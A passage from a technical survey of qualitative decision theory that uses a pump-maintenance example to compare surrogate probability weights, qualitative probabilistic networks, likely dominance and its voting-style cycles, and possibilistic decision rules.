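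This check doesn't show that any of the original three acts is better than another. In the two likeliest states, Wait gives 100 and 60 while Repair gives 80 and 80, so each is ahead in one place. Repair passes against Replace in the first two rounds, but over all three states it gives 80, 80 and 30 against 60, 60 and 60, so it is behind in the last place. Replace can no longer be ruled out, because the ranking leaves open that repairing a failing pump could be almost as bad as a breakdown.

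The manager can again rule out Replace without giving any utilities if she judges that the step from 60 to 80 is worth at least half as much as the step from 30 to 60. Repair's two gains are then worth at least as much as its one loss, even if all three states are equally likely.

People can sometimes compare the sizes of some steps between outcomes but not others. Such judgements fall between a plain order and a full utility scale. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin study decisions based on them when the probabilities are only partly known, and use linear programming to find which acts are not ruled out. In later work, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues define a general order for comparing acts using such judgements. It reduces to stochastic dominance when people can't compare any steps, and to the ordinary comparison of expected values when they can compare all of them.

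### Turning a ranking into stand-in numbers

Instead of leaving the choice open, the analyst can replace the ranking with one set of numbers that fits it. The best-known method is to average the extreme cases. For three states, the numbers are:

- sound: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18, or 0.61
- worn: (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 5/18, or 0.28
- failing: (0 + 0 + 1/3)/3 = 2/18, or 0.11

These are called rank-order centroid weights, because the average of the corners is the centre of the region that fits the ranking. With n items, the item ranked r has weight (1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/n)/n. With these weights, the expected utilities are 77.8 for Wait, 74.4 for Repair and 60 for Replace, so the company should wait.

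Analysts first used such weights for attributes, and Danielson, Ekenberg and Paulsson (2018), in *Utilizing Surrogate Numbers for Probability Elicitation*, adapted them to probabilities. Among the alternatives, rank-sum weights are proportional to 3, 2 and 1, and rank-reciprocal weights to 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The sum-reciprocal method divides the rank-sum numbers by 3, adds the reciprocals and rescales the totals. In the equal-ratio method, each weight is a fixed fraction of the one before. The table applies each method to the pump.

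| Method | Sound | Worn | Failing | Test sum | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-order centroid | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 1.67 | Wait |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 2.00 | Tie |
| Sum reciprocal | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 2.09 | Repair |
| Rank sum | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.17 | Repair |
| Equal ratio (0.716) | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 2.44 | Repair |

The expert's opinion is the same in every row. All five methods fit her ranking, so none of them could bring back Replace. They can affect the decision only where the ranking leaves it open, and there the formula partly determines the answer. The main objection to stand-in numbers is therefore that they add information nobody gave.

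Their defenders reply that the company has to choose something, and that computer simulations show which formula works best. Barron and Barrett (1996) ran an influential test in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights*. A computer generated "true" weights and random scores for the options. It then kept only the order of the weights, used each formula to turn that order into stand-in weights, and checked whether the same option still came first. All three formulas did well, and centroid weights were the most accurate.

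Danielson and Ekenberg (2016), in *A Robustness Study of State-of-the-Art Surrogate Weights for MCDM*, object that the result depends heavily on how the computer draws the true weights. If all sets of weights that add up to 1 are equally likely, the average of those with a given order is exactly the centroid, so the test favours centroid weights. Roberts and Goodwin instead gave the most important attribute 100 points and each of the others a random number from 0 to 100, then rescaled the points. With three attributes, the larger random number averages 67 and the smaller 33, so the average points are 100, 67 and 33, which matches the 3, 2, 1 pattern of rank-sum weights. In their test, rank-sum weights came first and centroid weights second.

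Danielson and colleagues drew half of the true probabilities in each way. With three acts and three results per act, each of the four formulas they tested found the best act in about 87 per cent of trials. With twelve acts and twelve results per act, the rates were 76.3 per cent for sum reciprocal, 74.8 for centroid, 74.4 for rank sum and 67.9 for rank reciprocal. The choice of formula therefore matters little in an average small problem. But the results' values were random, so one act was often well ahead, whereas Wait and Repair are close enough that the formula determines which of them is chosen.

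*An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (Burk and Nehring, 2023) instead compares the stand-ins from eight methods with a large sample of weights that people actually gave. On average, the sum-reciprocal method was closest on all four measures. The equal-ratio method with a ratio of 0.716 did just as well on three of them, and rank sum was generally next. Centroid weights did relatively poorly, which suggests that their success in simulations came largely from how the simulations drew the true weights. However, the comparison assumes that the weights people gave were right, and such weights depend on how the analyst asks for them. It also covers only attribute weights, and nobody knows whether people's probabilities follow the same pattern.

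The manager's swing weights for supply, cost and discolouration were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If she had only ranked the three, centroid weights would have been 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. This would have raised the implied price of an hour without water from £2,800 to about £3,700, a figure she could check as before. Ratios may be better if she can give them without much trouble. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated judgements with random errors, and in some conditions ratios still led to better decisions than rankings.

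### Adding rough strengths

People often know roughly how far apart items are, as well as their order. Danielson and colleagues let them say that one item is as probable as the next, slightly more probable, more probable or much more probable, and count these as zero, one, two or three steps. The formulas then use each item's position on the scale of steps instead of its rank. In the Simos method, a similar technique for attributes, people put cards in order and insert blank cards to show larger gaps.

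In the simulations, allowing all these strengths raised the sum-reciprocal method's success rate from 87.0 to 91.3 per cent with three acts and three results, and from 76.3 to 78.7 per cent with twelve of each. These gains assume that people's steps match their true probabilities, which would be hard with phrases as vague as "much more probable".

Danielson and colleagues also describe a real choice about a computer system written in the programming language Prolog. The staff could rewrite it in C or look for a better version of Prolog. They thought looking for a better Prolog would most likely fail to deliver a full prototype on time, and that this would be by far the worst result. Using only the order of the probabilities and values, the sum-reciprocal method gave Prolog the higher expected value, 0.19 against 0.16 for C. Adding the staff's judgements of strength, such as "much more probable",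 gave C the higher value, 0.16 against 0.14.

Danielson and colleagues take this as a reason to ask for strengths, and a separate analysis with ranges of probabilities also gave some support to C. But they mention that the choice would reverse again with a change of a single step, making the prototype "more probable" to fail instead of "much more" and separating two results that had been level. The pump has the same problem. If sound is slightly more probable than worn, and worn is more probable than failing, the positions are 1, 2 and 4. The test sum is then 1.63 with the centroid formula (wait), 2.00 with sum reciprocal (either) and 2.13 with rank sum (repair), so the choice still depends on the formula.

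### Networks of plus and minus signs

A Bayesian network can have thousands of probabilities, and even ranking them would take a long time. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Michael Wellman proposed replacing each probability table with signs that show only the direction of each influence. *Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Wellman, 2013), an early paper that later appeared online, introduces the method, and *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (Wellman, 1990) develops it.

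A plus on the arrow from overload to overheating means overload never makes overheating less likely, whatever the other causes are. In symbols, P(overheating | overload, x) is at least P(overheating | no overload, x) for every combination x of the other causes. A minus means the reverse, a zero means no effect, and a question mark means the direction is unknown or varies. A yes-or-no effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs ten signs instead of 1,024 probabilities. For variables with more than two ordered states, a plus means that a higher value of the cause shifts the effect upwards in the sense of stochastic dominance.

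The signs of the effects along a chain multiply. Suppose overload affects the pump's seal only by overheating the bearing. If overload raises the probability of overheating by 0.3, and overheating raises the probability of seal damage by 0.5, then overload raises the probability of seal damage by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Two pluses therefore give a plus, a plus and a minus give a minus, and two minuses give a plus, so the analyst can work out the direction of the overall effect without knowing the 0.3 or the 0.5.

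When two paths lead to the same variable, their signs add:

| | + | − | 0 | ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

A plus and a minus give a question mark because the signs don't show how large each effect is. Suppose the pump vibrates heavily, which makes "failing" more likely, but its temperature is normal, which makes it less likely. The probability of "failing" could then rise or fall overall. Three pluses and one minus still give a question mark. When the direction of change in one variable is unknown, it is also unknown for any variable that depends on it, unless the influence between them is zero.

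The decision about the pump has this form. Repairing lowers the chance of a breakdown, and a breakdown is bad, so this path has a plus. Repairing also costs money, so the other path has a minus. The company therefore can't use the network to decide whether to repair. *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Liu and Wellman, 2013), which dates from 1998, gives the example of a flu jab that prevents illness but hurts.

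### What signs can still do

Signs can eliminate bad plans even when they can't identify the best one. Wellman describes a patient who may have a disease. A treatment makes a cure more likely but can have side effects, and a test gives some evidence of the disease but carries its own risk. There are eight ways to combine the choice of whether to test with a rule for when to treat. Some make no sense, such as treating only after a positive result without doing the test. Wellman shows, without any numbers, that only three plans can be best: do nothing, treat without testing, or test and treat only if the result is positive.

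Testing and then ignoring the result is clearly worse than making the same treatment decision without the test. It is harder to rule out testing and treating only if the result is negative. Wellman compares this plan with skipping the test and tossing a biased coin to decide whether to treat. He sets the chance of treatment equal to the chance that a sick patient tests negative. Sick patients are then just as likely to get the treatment as before, healthy ones are no more likely to get it, and nobody runs the risk of the test. The coin plan is therefore better. Since it is a mixture of treating everyone and treating no one, at least one of those two plans must be at least as good as the coin. (The average of Wait and Repair eliminated the patch in the same way.)

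We can also use signs to trace the effects of an observation through a network. *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) gives an algorithm that passes signs from one variable to its neighbours. It works against the arrows as well as along them, because if a failing pump is more likely to vibrate, a vibrating pump is more likely to be failing.

The algorithm also has to handle cases where, once an effect is known, evidence for one cause makes another less likely. *Decision Making in Qualitative Influence Diagrams* (Renooij and van der Gaag, 1998) gives an invented medical example in which tonsillitis and a respiratory infection both cause sore throats. A child with a severe sore throat has a 0.51 probability of tonsillitis. If the doctor then learns that the child has a respiratory infection, the probability falls to 0.22, because the infection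 already explains the sore throat. A qualitative network represents this with a minus sign between the two causes, which applies only when the effect is known.

Renooij and van der Gaag use another kind of sign to make decisions. Removing the child's tonsils helps if there is tonsillitis and does harm if there isn't, so the sign for its effect on utility is a question mark. A further sign, called a synergy, indicates that the operation is more worthwhile when the child has tonsillitis. If the doctor finds tonsillitis, she can recommend the operation from the two signs together. Repairing the pump likewise becomes more worthwhile as its condition gets worse, so the company would know to repair it if an inspection found wear, but it can't settle the choice before then.

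### Settling conflicts between signs

One way to resolve a question mark is to distinguish strong influences from weak ones. *Enhancing QPNs for Trade-off Resolution* (Renooij and van der Gaag 2013, first published in 1999) gives the example of antibiotics, which cure typhoid fever, a cause of diarrhoea, but also disturb the gut bacteria, which can cause diarrhoea too. An influence is called strong if it changes a probability by at least 0.30 and weak if the change is at most 0.30. Both links through typhoid are strong, so that path lowers the probability of diarrhoea by at least 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Both links through the bacteria are weak, so that path raises it by at most 0.09. Overall, then, antibiotics can't make diarrhoea more likely.

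The expert doesn't have to give the cut-off, as long as every influence she calls strong is at least as large as every one she calls weak. But the method can't always compare paths of different lengths. If the cut-off is 0.30, two strong links in a row might change a probability by only 0.09, while a single weak link could change it by up to 0.30.

Liu and Wellman instead bring in numbers gradually. Their program starts with the signs, and if these leave the direction ambiguous, it uses the numerical tables to remove one variable from the network and tries the signs again. In tests on random ten-variable networks where the exact calculation gave a clear direction, the program removed about 70 per cent as many variables as the full calculation in sparsely connected networks, and about 85 per cent as many in densely connected ones. They also prove that resolving such ambiguities is NP-hard,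 so in the worst case it may be no easier than the full numerical calculation.

This approach reduces computing time, but experts still have to supply every probability in case the program needs it. Liu and Wellman suggest that this is perhaps the main reason qualitative methods had seen little practical use, since a company that needs a full numerical model as a fallback may as well use it for everything.

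## Choosing from orderings alone

The methods in the previous section identify the act with the highest expected utility when the orderings determine it, and otherwise leave the choice open. Some researchers in qualitative decision theory gave up maximizing expected utility and looked for rules for choosing an act directly from an ordering of events by likelihood and an ordering of outcomes by value. One is the likely dominance rule, which ranks act f above act g when the event that f turns out better is more likely than the event that g does.

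Waiting is better than repairing if the pump is sound, and worse if it is worn or failing. The expert thinks the pump is more likely to be worn or failing than sound (0.55 against 0.45), so the rule ranks Repair above Wait. Repair also ranks above Replace, because it is better unless the pump is failing, which is less likely than not. Wait and Replace are equally good if the pump is worn, so only the other two states matter, and Wait ranks higher because the pump is more likely to be sound than failing. The full order is Repair, Wait, Replace, the same as with expected utility. The expert only has to compare the likelihoods of three pairs of events, and the manager only has to say which outcome is better in each state.

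The idea predates its use in artificial intelligence. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2008), in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, trace it to a 1953 suggestion by Weaver about choices with known probabilities. They also mention experiments by Blavatskyy that support it as a description of how people choose.

### Three sizes of difference

Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a general method that covers both likely dominance and expected utility. It compares two acts in each state, then combines the results. Expected utility weights the size of each difference by the probability of the state. Wait minus Repair is +20 if the pump is sound, −20 if it is worn and −30 if it is failing. The likely dominance rule replaces these differences with +1, −1 and −1. Bouyssou and Pirlot prove that the rule's main distinctive feature is that it allows only three sizes of difference: better, equal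 and worse.

The rule does well on Wait and Repair because the differences between them, 20, 20 and 30, are similar in size. If worn is at least as likely as failing, the rule and expected utility can disagree about these two acts only when the probability of sound is between 0.50 and 0.56. For example, when the probabilities of sound, worn and failing are 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24, the rule favours waiting and expected utility favours a repair.

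With different utilities in the same order, the rule can put the worst option first. Lowering Repair's two 80s to 65, as in the first section, changes the differences to +35, −5 and −30. The rule still counts them as +1, −1 and −1, so it still puts Repair first, although Repair now has the lowest expected utility.

The rule always agrees with expected utility when there are only two levels of outcome. Suppose the company cares only about whether the water supply survives the winter. Every difference between a good and a bad outcome is then the same size, so the act with the higher expected utility is the one more likely to succeed where the other fails.

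### Why no other rule is possible

In *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, Fargier and Perny (2013, first published in 1999) ask which rules are purely ordinal. Their central requirement, which later papers call ordinal invariance, is that the preference between two acts may depend only on which act is better in each state, or whether they are equal there. They also assume that every act is as good as itself, that the person can compare any two outcomes, and that a better outcome is better in every state that matters. They prove that the likely dominance rule is the only one possible under these conditions.

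The proof has two steps. Take any two acts, f and g, and two outcomes, one good and one bad, such as £100 and nothing. Let f′ be a bet that pays £100 in every state where f is at least as good as g, and nothing otherwise. Let g′ be a bet that pays £100 in every state where g is at least as good as f, and nothing otherwise. In each state, f′ compares with g′ exactly as f compares with g, so ordinal invariance requires the person to prefer f to g exactly when she prefers f′ to g′.

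The second step uses Savage's definition of likelihood. The two bets have the same prize, so preferring f′ to g′ means thinking that f′ is more likely to pay. Both bets pay in states where f and g are equally good, so those states cancel out, which leaves the likely dominance rule. For the pump, the choice between waiting and repairing has to match the choice between £100 if the pump is sound and £100 if it is worn or failing.

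The proof is so short because nearly all of the result follows from ordinal invariance. Anyone who accepts this condition has agreed that a gain of 1 point and a gain of 1,000 should count the same. Bouyssou and Pirlot object that the condition is specific to this kind of rule, so it doesn't help in comparing the rule with more traditional ones.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Ignoring sizes can also make the rule inconsistent. Suppose three firms offer service contracts, and each firm does better work on some pumps than on others. The probabilities that a pump is sound, worn or failing are now 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

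| Contract | Sound (0.40) | Worn (0.35) | Failing (0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Contract A turns out better than B if the pump is sound or worn, which has probability 0.75. B is better than C if the pump is sound or failing, which has probability 0.65. But C is better than A if the pump is worn or failing, which has probability 0.60. The rule therefore ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A. An analyst who compared two contracts, kept the winner and compared it with the third could end up with any of the three, depending on which two they compared first.

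Expected utility favours A, even though nobody has said how good the middle outcome is. Call its utility m, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The expected utilities are 0.40 + 0.35m for A, 0.25 + 0.40m for B and 0.35 + 0.25m for C. A is ahead of B by 0.15 − 0.05m and ahead of C by 0.05 + 0.10m, and both differences are positive for every m from 0 to 1. The rule ranks C above A, even though A has the higher expected utility for everyone who agrees on the order of the outcomes.

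Fargier and Perny use a similar example in which each state has a probability of one third. The rule's preferences form a cycle there too, but the example is weaker evidence against the rule because each act has an equal chance of the best, middle and worst outcomes. All three acts therefore have the same expected utility whatever m is, and no choice among them is a mistake. With unequal probabilities, following the rule from A to C makes the company worse off.

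The circle is the voting paradox that the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If each state is a group of voters, its probability is the group's share of the vote, and the contracts are the candidates, then A beats B by 75 votes to 25, B beats C by 65 to 35, and C beats A by 60 to 40.

Kenneth Arrow showed in the 1950s that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He considered methods that turn any set of voters' rankings of three or more candidates into a consistent overall ranking. If such a method respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two candidates only by how voters order those two, then the same voter always decides. Ordinal invariance resembles the second condition, with states in place of voters.

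The company could run into a circle, but won't necessarily. The three acts in the original pump table don't form one, and an analyst can check any short list by comparing every pair. But this check only finds contradictions, so it wouldn't have caught the mistake about the repair worth 65, where the rule gave a consistent order with the worst act on top.

### Likelihoods that remove the circle

With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the contracts no longer form a circle and rank in the order A, B, C. A now beats C because the sound state, the only one where A is better, is more likely than the worn and failing states combined. The circle in the table arises whenever all three states have probabilities below one half, so the pump expert's figures of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 would also produce it.

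To rule out circles in general, each state has to be more likely than all the less likely ones together. Researchers call such probabilities big-stepped. The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 qualify, because 0.6 is more than 0.3 + 0.1 and 0.3 is more than 0.1. The rule then works like alphabetical order. The act that is better in the most likely state wins. If two acts are equal there, the rule moves to the next most likely state, and so on.

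Fargier and Perny prove that this is the only possibility if there are at least three levels of outcome and the preferences over all conceivable acts are complete and transitive. Two equally likely states are enough to violate transitivity. Suppose the pump is either sound or worn, with equal likelihood, and three acts have the outcomes (best, middle), (worst, best) and (middle, worst), where the first entry is the outcome for a sound pump. The first act ties with the second because each is better in one state, and the second ties with the third for the same reason. Yet the first is better than the third in both states.

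Consistency requires the rule to use less likely states only to break ties, however much is at stake in them. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the rule ranks waiting above repairing because waiting is better if the pump is sound. Waiting also has the higher expected utility, at 78 against 75. Suppose a breakdown would also flood a hospital, lowering the utility of that outcome from 0 to −400. The expected utility of waiting falls to 38, but the rule still ranks it above repairing. Any utility below −30 for a breakdown would give repairing the higher expected utility.

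Big-stepped probabilities also become rare as the number of states grows. If all sets of probabilities are equally likely, three quarters of the sets for three states are big-stepped. With five states, the share is about 12 per cent. With ten, it is about one in ten million, and the least likely state must have a probability below 1/512.

Ignoring a state is reasonable if it is implausible enough. In *Generalized Qualitative Probability* (2014), which first appeared in 1996, Lehmann defines one state as more plausible than another if the gap is so wide that outcomes in the less plausible state shouldn't influence the choice when both are possible. One mathematical model of this allows infinitely small probabilities. That might suit a meteorite strike on the pumping station, but not a one in ten chance that the pump is failing.

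### Giving up some comparisons

A weaker requirement is that only strict preferences must be transitive. Acts may still be equally good or impossible to compare. Fargier and Perny show that one group of states then controls the choice, much like an oligarchy in voting. If one act is better than another in every state of this group, it is preferred. If each act is better in some of the group's states, neither is strictly preferred. If the expert has no idea which states are more likely, the group contains all of them, and an act can be preferred only if it is at least as good as the other in every state.

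*Qualitative decision theory* (Dubois, Fargier and colleagues, 2002) connects this result with a way of ranking events that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. An event is as plausible as its most plausible state, so adding less plausible states to it makes no difference. The likely dominance rule then ranks f above g if the most plausible state in which f is better is more plausible than any state in which g is better. *Qualitative Decision Theory with preference relations and comparative uncertainty* (Dubois, Fargier and Perny, 2003) shows that adding unanimity and anonymity conditions forces a ranking of this kind.

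Suppose the pump expert says that sound and worn are equally plausible, and that failing is less plausible. Waiting is better if the pump is sound, and repairing is better if it is worn, so the rule can't choose between them. The possibility of a breakdown doesn't change this, because failing is less plausible than the other two states. If she finds sound slightly more plausible than worn, the rule favours waiting, regardless of the possible breakdown. The 2002 paper concludes that such rules are sometimes indecisive and sometimes overconfident. Dubois and Fargier also warn, in *Qualitative decision rules under uncertainty*, that methods focused on the most plausible states can be too adventurous.

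Fargier and Perny looked for other ways to avoid the problem. Letting the order of the outcomes vary from state to state doesn't help. Nor does requiring transitivity only among the available acts, if these include every way of assigning three outcomes to three states. Forbidding only preference cycles gives some state an absolute veto, meaning that no act can be strictly preferred to another if it is worse in that state. They conclude that ordinal invariance is the condition to weaken.

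### Comparing outcomes across states

We have good reason to weaken ordinal invariance, because it stops a manager from using her ranking of outcomes to compare an outcome in one state with an outcome in another. The condition makes sense in an election, where ballots don't show whether one voter's second choice is worth more to her than another voter's is to him. In a decision, the same manager judges the outcomes in every state, and Fargier and Perny's theorem even assumes that she has a single ranking that applies in all of them.

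In the contracts example, this matters for A and C. C is better by one step in each of two states. It improves the outcome from middle to best if the pump is worn (probability 0.35) and from worst to middle if it is failing (probability 0.25). A is better in only one state (probability 0.40), but it improves the outcome there by both steps, from worst to best. Because 0.40 is greater than both 0.35 and 0.25, A is ahead on both steps, however large each one is.

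Stochastic dominance captures this argument because it compares how likely the acts are to reach each level of outcome. Fargier and Perny suggest a version that needs only an ordering of events. Contract A delivers the best outcome if the pump is sound, B if it is failing and C if it is worn. A delivers at least the middle outcome if the pump is sound or worn, B if it is sound or failing, and C if it is worn or failing. If sound is likelier than worn, and worn likelier than failing, A is the most likely to reach both levels, so it is preferred to B and C. The likely dominance rule prefers C to A, but this requires the further judgement that worn and failing together are likelier than sound.

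Stochastic dominance can break ordinal invariance. In the previous section, the contractor with outcomes (80, 60, 30) dominated the one with (60, 80, 30) if the pump was at least as likely to be sound as worn. Suppose the outcomes are instead (60, 60, 30) and (30, 80, 30). The first contractor is still better if the pump is sound, worse if it is worn and equal if it is failing, so ordinal invariance requires the same preference as before. But now only the second contractor can achieve 80, so neither dominates, and the choice depends on how much better 80 is than 60.

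Stochastic dominance is always transitive but often leaves acts unranked, as it did with the three acts in the original pump table.

Fargier and Perny also suggest comparing how likely each act is to reach a target. This gives a consistent order because each act has only one event to compare. For the pump, the choice depends on the target. With a target of 60, the choice is Replace, which always reaches it. With a target of 80, it is Repair, which reaches it if the pump is sound or worn, and with a target of 100, it is Wait. The method agrees with expected utility if the company cares only about reaching its target. Otherwise, choosing the target involves an unstated judgement about value.

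The comparison with voting holds better where a person has no common scale. According to Walasek and Brown (2023), Arrow's theorem severely limits how rational one person's choices can be if there is no universal scale of value. If the manager could rank the options separately on cost, supply and water quality, but couldn't compare a gain on one with a loss on another, the three attributes would be like three voters. Swing weighting avoids the problem because it requires her to make those comparisons.

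### Comparing likelihood and value side by side

*Coping with Ethical Uncertainty* (Welch, 2017), a philosophy paper, proposes a way to choose between two acts by comparing likelihood and value separately. Each act has a state in which it does relatively well. The person asks which of these states is more plausible, and which of the two good outcomes is better. If one act is ahead on both questions, or ahead on one and level on the other, she should choose it. If the acts are level on both, she can choose either. If one act has the more plausible state and the other has the better outcome, she suspends judgement. Of the nine possible combinations of answers, two are conflicts of this kind and one is a tie.

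Welch applies this to Immanuel Kant's example of a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Telling the truth saves your friend if the murderer doesn't believe you, and lying saves him if the murderer does. The good outcome is the same either way, so only plausibility matters. If the murderer will probably not believe you, telling the truth is the better choice. Because the example has only two levels of outcome, likely dominance and expected utility would give the same advice.

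The method is less safe when there are more levels, because it compares only the good outcomes. Suppose the pump is sound with probability 0.55 and worn with probability 0.45. Leaving a sound pump alone has a utility of 100 and repairing a worn one has a utility of 80, so the good outcome of waiting is both more likely and better. But repairing a sound pump also has a utility of 80, while leaving a worn one alone leads to a breakdown, with a utility of 0. The expected utility is therefore 55 for waiting and 80 for repairing.

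The mistake comes from an assumption in the calculation behind the method. In *Decision Theory and Rational Choice*, a talk about choosing between rival theories, Welch (2009) assumes that a wrong choice loses as much utility as the right one would have gained. For the pump, this would give repairing a sound pump a utility of −100, when it is really only 20 points worse than waiting. Welch restricts the assumption to cases without reliable numerical utilities, where nobody can check it.

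The manager could avoid this by comparing each act's advantage over the other in the state that favours it, instead of comparing the acts' good outcomes. Waiting has an advantage of 20 if the pump is sound, and repairing has an advantage of 80 if it is worn. Waiting is now favoured by the likelier state and repairing by the larger advantage, so the method correctly gives no decision. When there are only two states, an act that is better in the likelier state and has the larger advantage must have the higher expected utility. But the manager then has to compare differences in value between outcomes, which requires more information than a ranking of the outcomes.

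The 2009 version also covered cases in which the person can't compare the plausibilities or the utilities, and reached a result in 13 of 16 combinations. Some of those results treat values that the person can't compare as if they were equal. For example, if the manager doesn't know which outcome is better, the more plausible state determines the choice. That could be a serious mistake if one of the outcomes is a breakdown.

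Welch handles doubts about the likelihoods by attaching a level of confidence to each. For example, medium confidence that a state's plausibility is high ranks above low confidence that it is medium, but can't be compared with high confidence that it is medium. When there are more than two acts, Welch compares them two at a time and keeps the winner. He acknowledges that this assumes transitive preferences, and the contracts example shows that a pairwise rule can produce intransitive ones.

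### How much each kind of model needs to know

Welch recommends his method only when the person can't give numbers or even ranges. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, arrange decision models by how much they need to know about the states:

| What the model needs | What the pump company would have |
|---|---|
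| States and their probabilities | 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 |
| States and an ordering by plausibility | Sound, then worn, then failing |
| States only | The three rows of utilities, with no idea which state is likelier |
| No states, only possible outcomes | A list of what each act might lead to |

Likely dominance and stochastic dominance both belong to the second level, although stochastic dominance makes better use of the ordering of outcomes. At the third level, the company can still rule out an act that is worse in every state, such as hiring the contractor whose repair was always 5 points worse. At the fourth, it knows only that one contractor's repair may score 80 or 30 and the other's 75 or 25, so it can no longer say that the first will be better whatever the pump's condition.

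Ben Larbi and colleagues study this last level and propose two conditions. The first is that the best acts in a list stay the best when others drop out. The second is that if every outcome of act A is better than every outcome of act B, adding the same new outcome to both must not make B better than A. These mild-looking conditions imply that only the best and worst outcomes of each act can matter.

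One rule that meets them, proposed by Leonid Hurwicz, scores each act by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes. It needs numerical values for the outcomes, not just their order. For the pump, Wait has a worst outcome of 0 and a best of 100, Repair has 30 and 80, and Replace has 60 for both. The rule chooses Wait if the weight on the worst outcome is below 0.4 and Replace if it is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, all three acts score 60. Repair is never the sole choice, although it has the highest expected utility with the expert's probabilities.

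## Coarse scales shared by likelihood and value

The likely dominance rule never compares a likelihood with a value, so it can't weigh a small chance of a breakdown against a likely small saving. Other qualitative methods make this comparison by grading likelihood and value on one short scale. The pump expert might use five grades to rate how plausible each state is, and the manager might use the same five to rate how good each outcome is. Neither would have to give a figure such as 0.35 or 60.

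### A cautious rule and an optimistic one

The grades for likelihood come from possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed. On a scale from 0 to 4, 0 means that a state is impossible and 4 means that it would be no surprise. At least one state must have grade 4, but the grades don't have to add up to a fixed total. An event gets the highest grade among its states. If the expert grades sound, worn and failing as 4, 3 and 1, then "worn or failing" has grade 3.

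| | Sound | Worn | Failing | Cautious score | Optimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Repair | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Replace | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *Possibility* | 4 | 3 | 1 | | |
| *Implausibility (4 minus possibility)* | 0 | 1 | 3 | | |

The cautious rule takes the larger of the implausibility and the act's utility in each state, and the smallest result is the act's score. For Wait, the results are 4, 2 and 3, so the score is 2. For Repair, all three are 3, so the score is 3 and the company should repair. The optimistic rule takes the smaller of the possibility and the utility in each state, and the largest result is the score. For Wait, the results are 4, 2 and 0, so the score is 4 and the company should wait. If π(s) is the possibility of state s and u(s) is the act's utility there, the cautious score is min max(4 − π(s), u(s)) and the optimistic score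 is max min(π(s), u(s)), where the outer min and max are over the states.

An act has a cautious score of at least 3 if its outcome is at level 3 or better in every state with a possibility of 2 or more. To score 4, it needs the best outcome in every state that is possible at all. The level at which a state becomes plausible enough to matter is therefore not fixed, and according to *Using arguments for making decisions* (2012), it depends on the decision. If the expert knew nothing and gave every state level 4, the cautious score would be the act's worst outcome, and the company would replace the pump.

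The two rules give different answers about the pump, and the theory gives the manager no basis for choosing between them. Under expected utility, everyone uses the same rule, and a person's attitude to risk is part of her utility function. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, ask how a decision maker would know whether she was an optimist or a pessimist, and what she should do if she was unsure. Their own rule scores each act with a pair of levels, one for the possibility of the best outcome and one for the possibility of the worst.

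Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, show that the scores are medians, whereas expected utility is an average. For example, the cautious score for Wait is the median of five numbers. Three are its utility levels, 0, 2 and 4. The other two are the company's certainty of getting at least 2, which is the implausibility of "failing" (3), and its certainty of getting 4, which is the implausibility of "worn or failing" (1). The median of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.

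A median often stays the same when one of the values changes. In an example from the same paper, the organisers of a lottery you have entered change the prize from a seaside trip to a mountain trip, which you like less. Under these rules, the new lottery is either as good as the old one, because winning isn't plausible enough for the prize to matter, or as good as the mountain trip itself, because you treat winning as settled. Under expected utility, it is worse than both. Dubois and colleagues say that averaging treats the decision as if people faced it repeatedly, and they intend their rules for choices made only once. But Savage's postulates are also about single choices, and they still lead to averaging.

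### What the shared scale assumes

These rules assume commensurability, meaning that degrees of likelihood and degrees of value can be placed on one common scale. Ranking the states and outcomes separately isn't enough. For example, changing the possibilities from 4, 3 and 1 to 4, 3 and 2 keeps the states in the same order but gives all three acts a cautious score of 2. If the possibility of "failing" rises to 3, Replace alone ranks first.

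The analyst can match the two scales by offering bets. Suppose a bet brings a breakdown if the pump is failing and the best outcome otherwise. Its cautious score is 3, because that is the implausibility of "failing". If the manager finds repairing a sound pump exactly as good as this bet, that outcome belongs at level 3. This is a standard gamble with a grade of possibility in place of a probability. *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (Weng, 2012) identifies the axiom that makes the scales commensurable. It states that every sure outcome is exactly as good as some bet between the best outcome and the worst. With five levels there are very few such bets, so a real outcome could easily fall between two of them.

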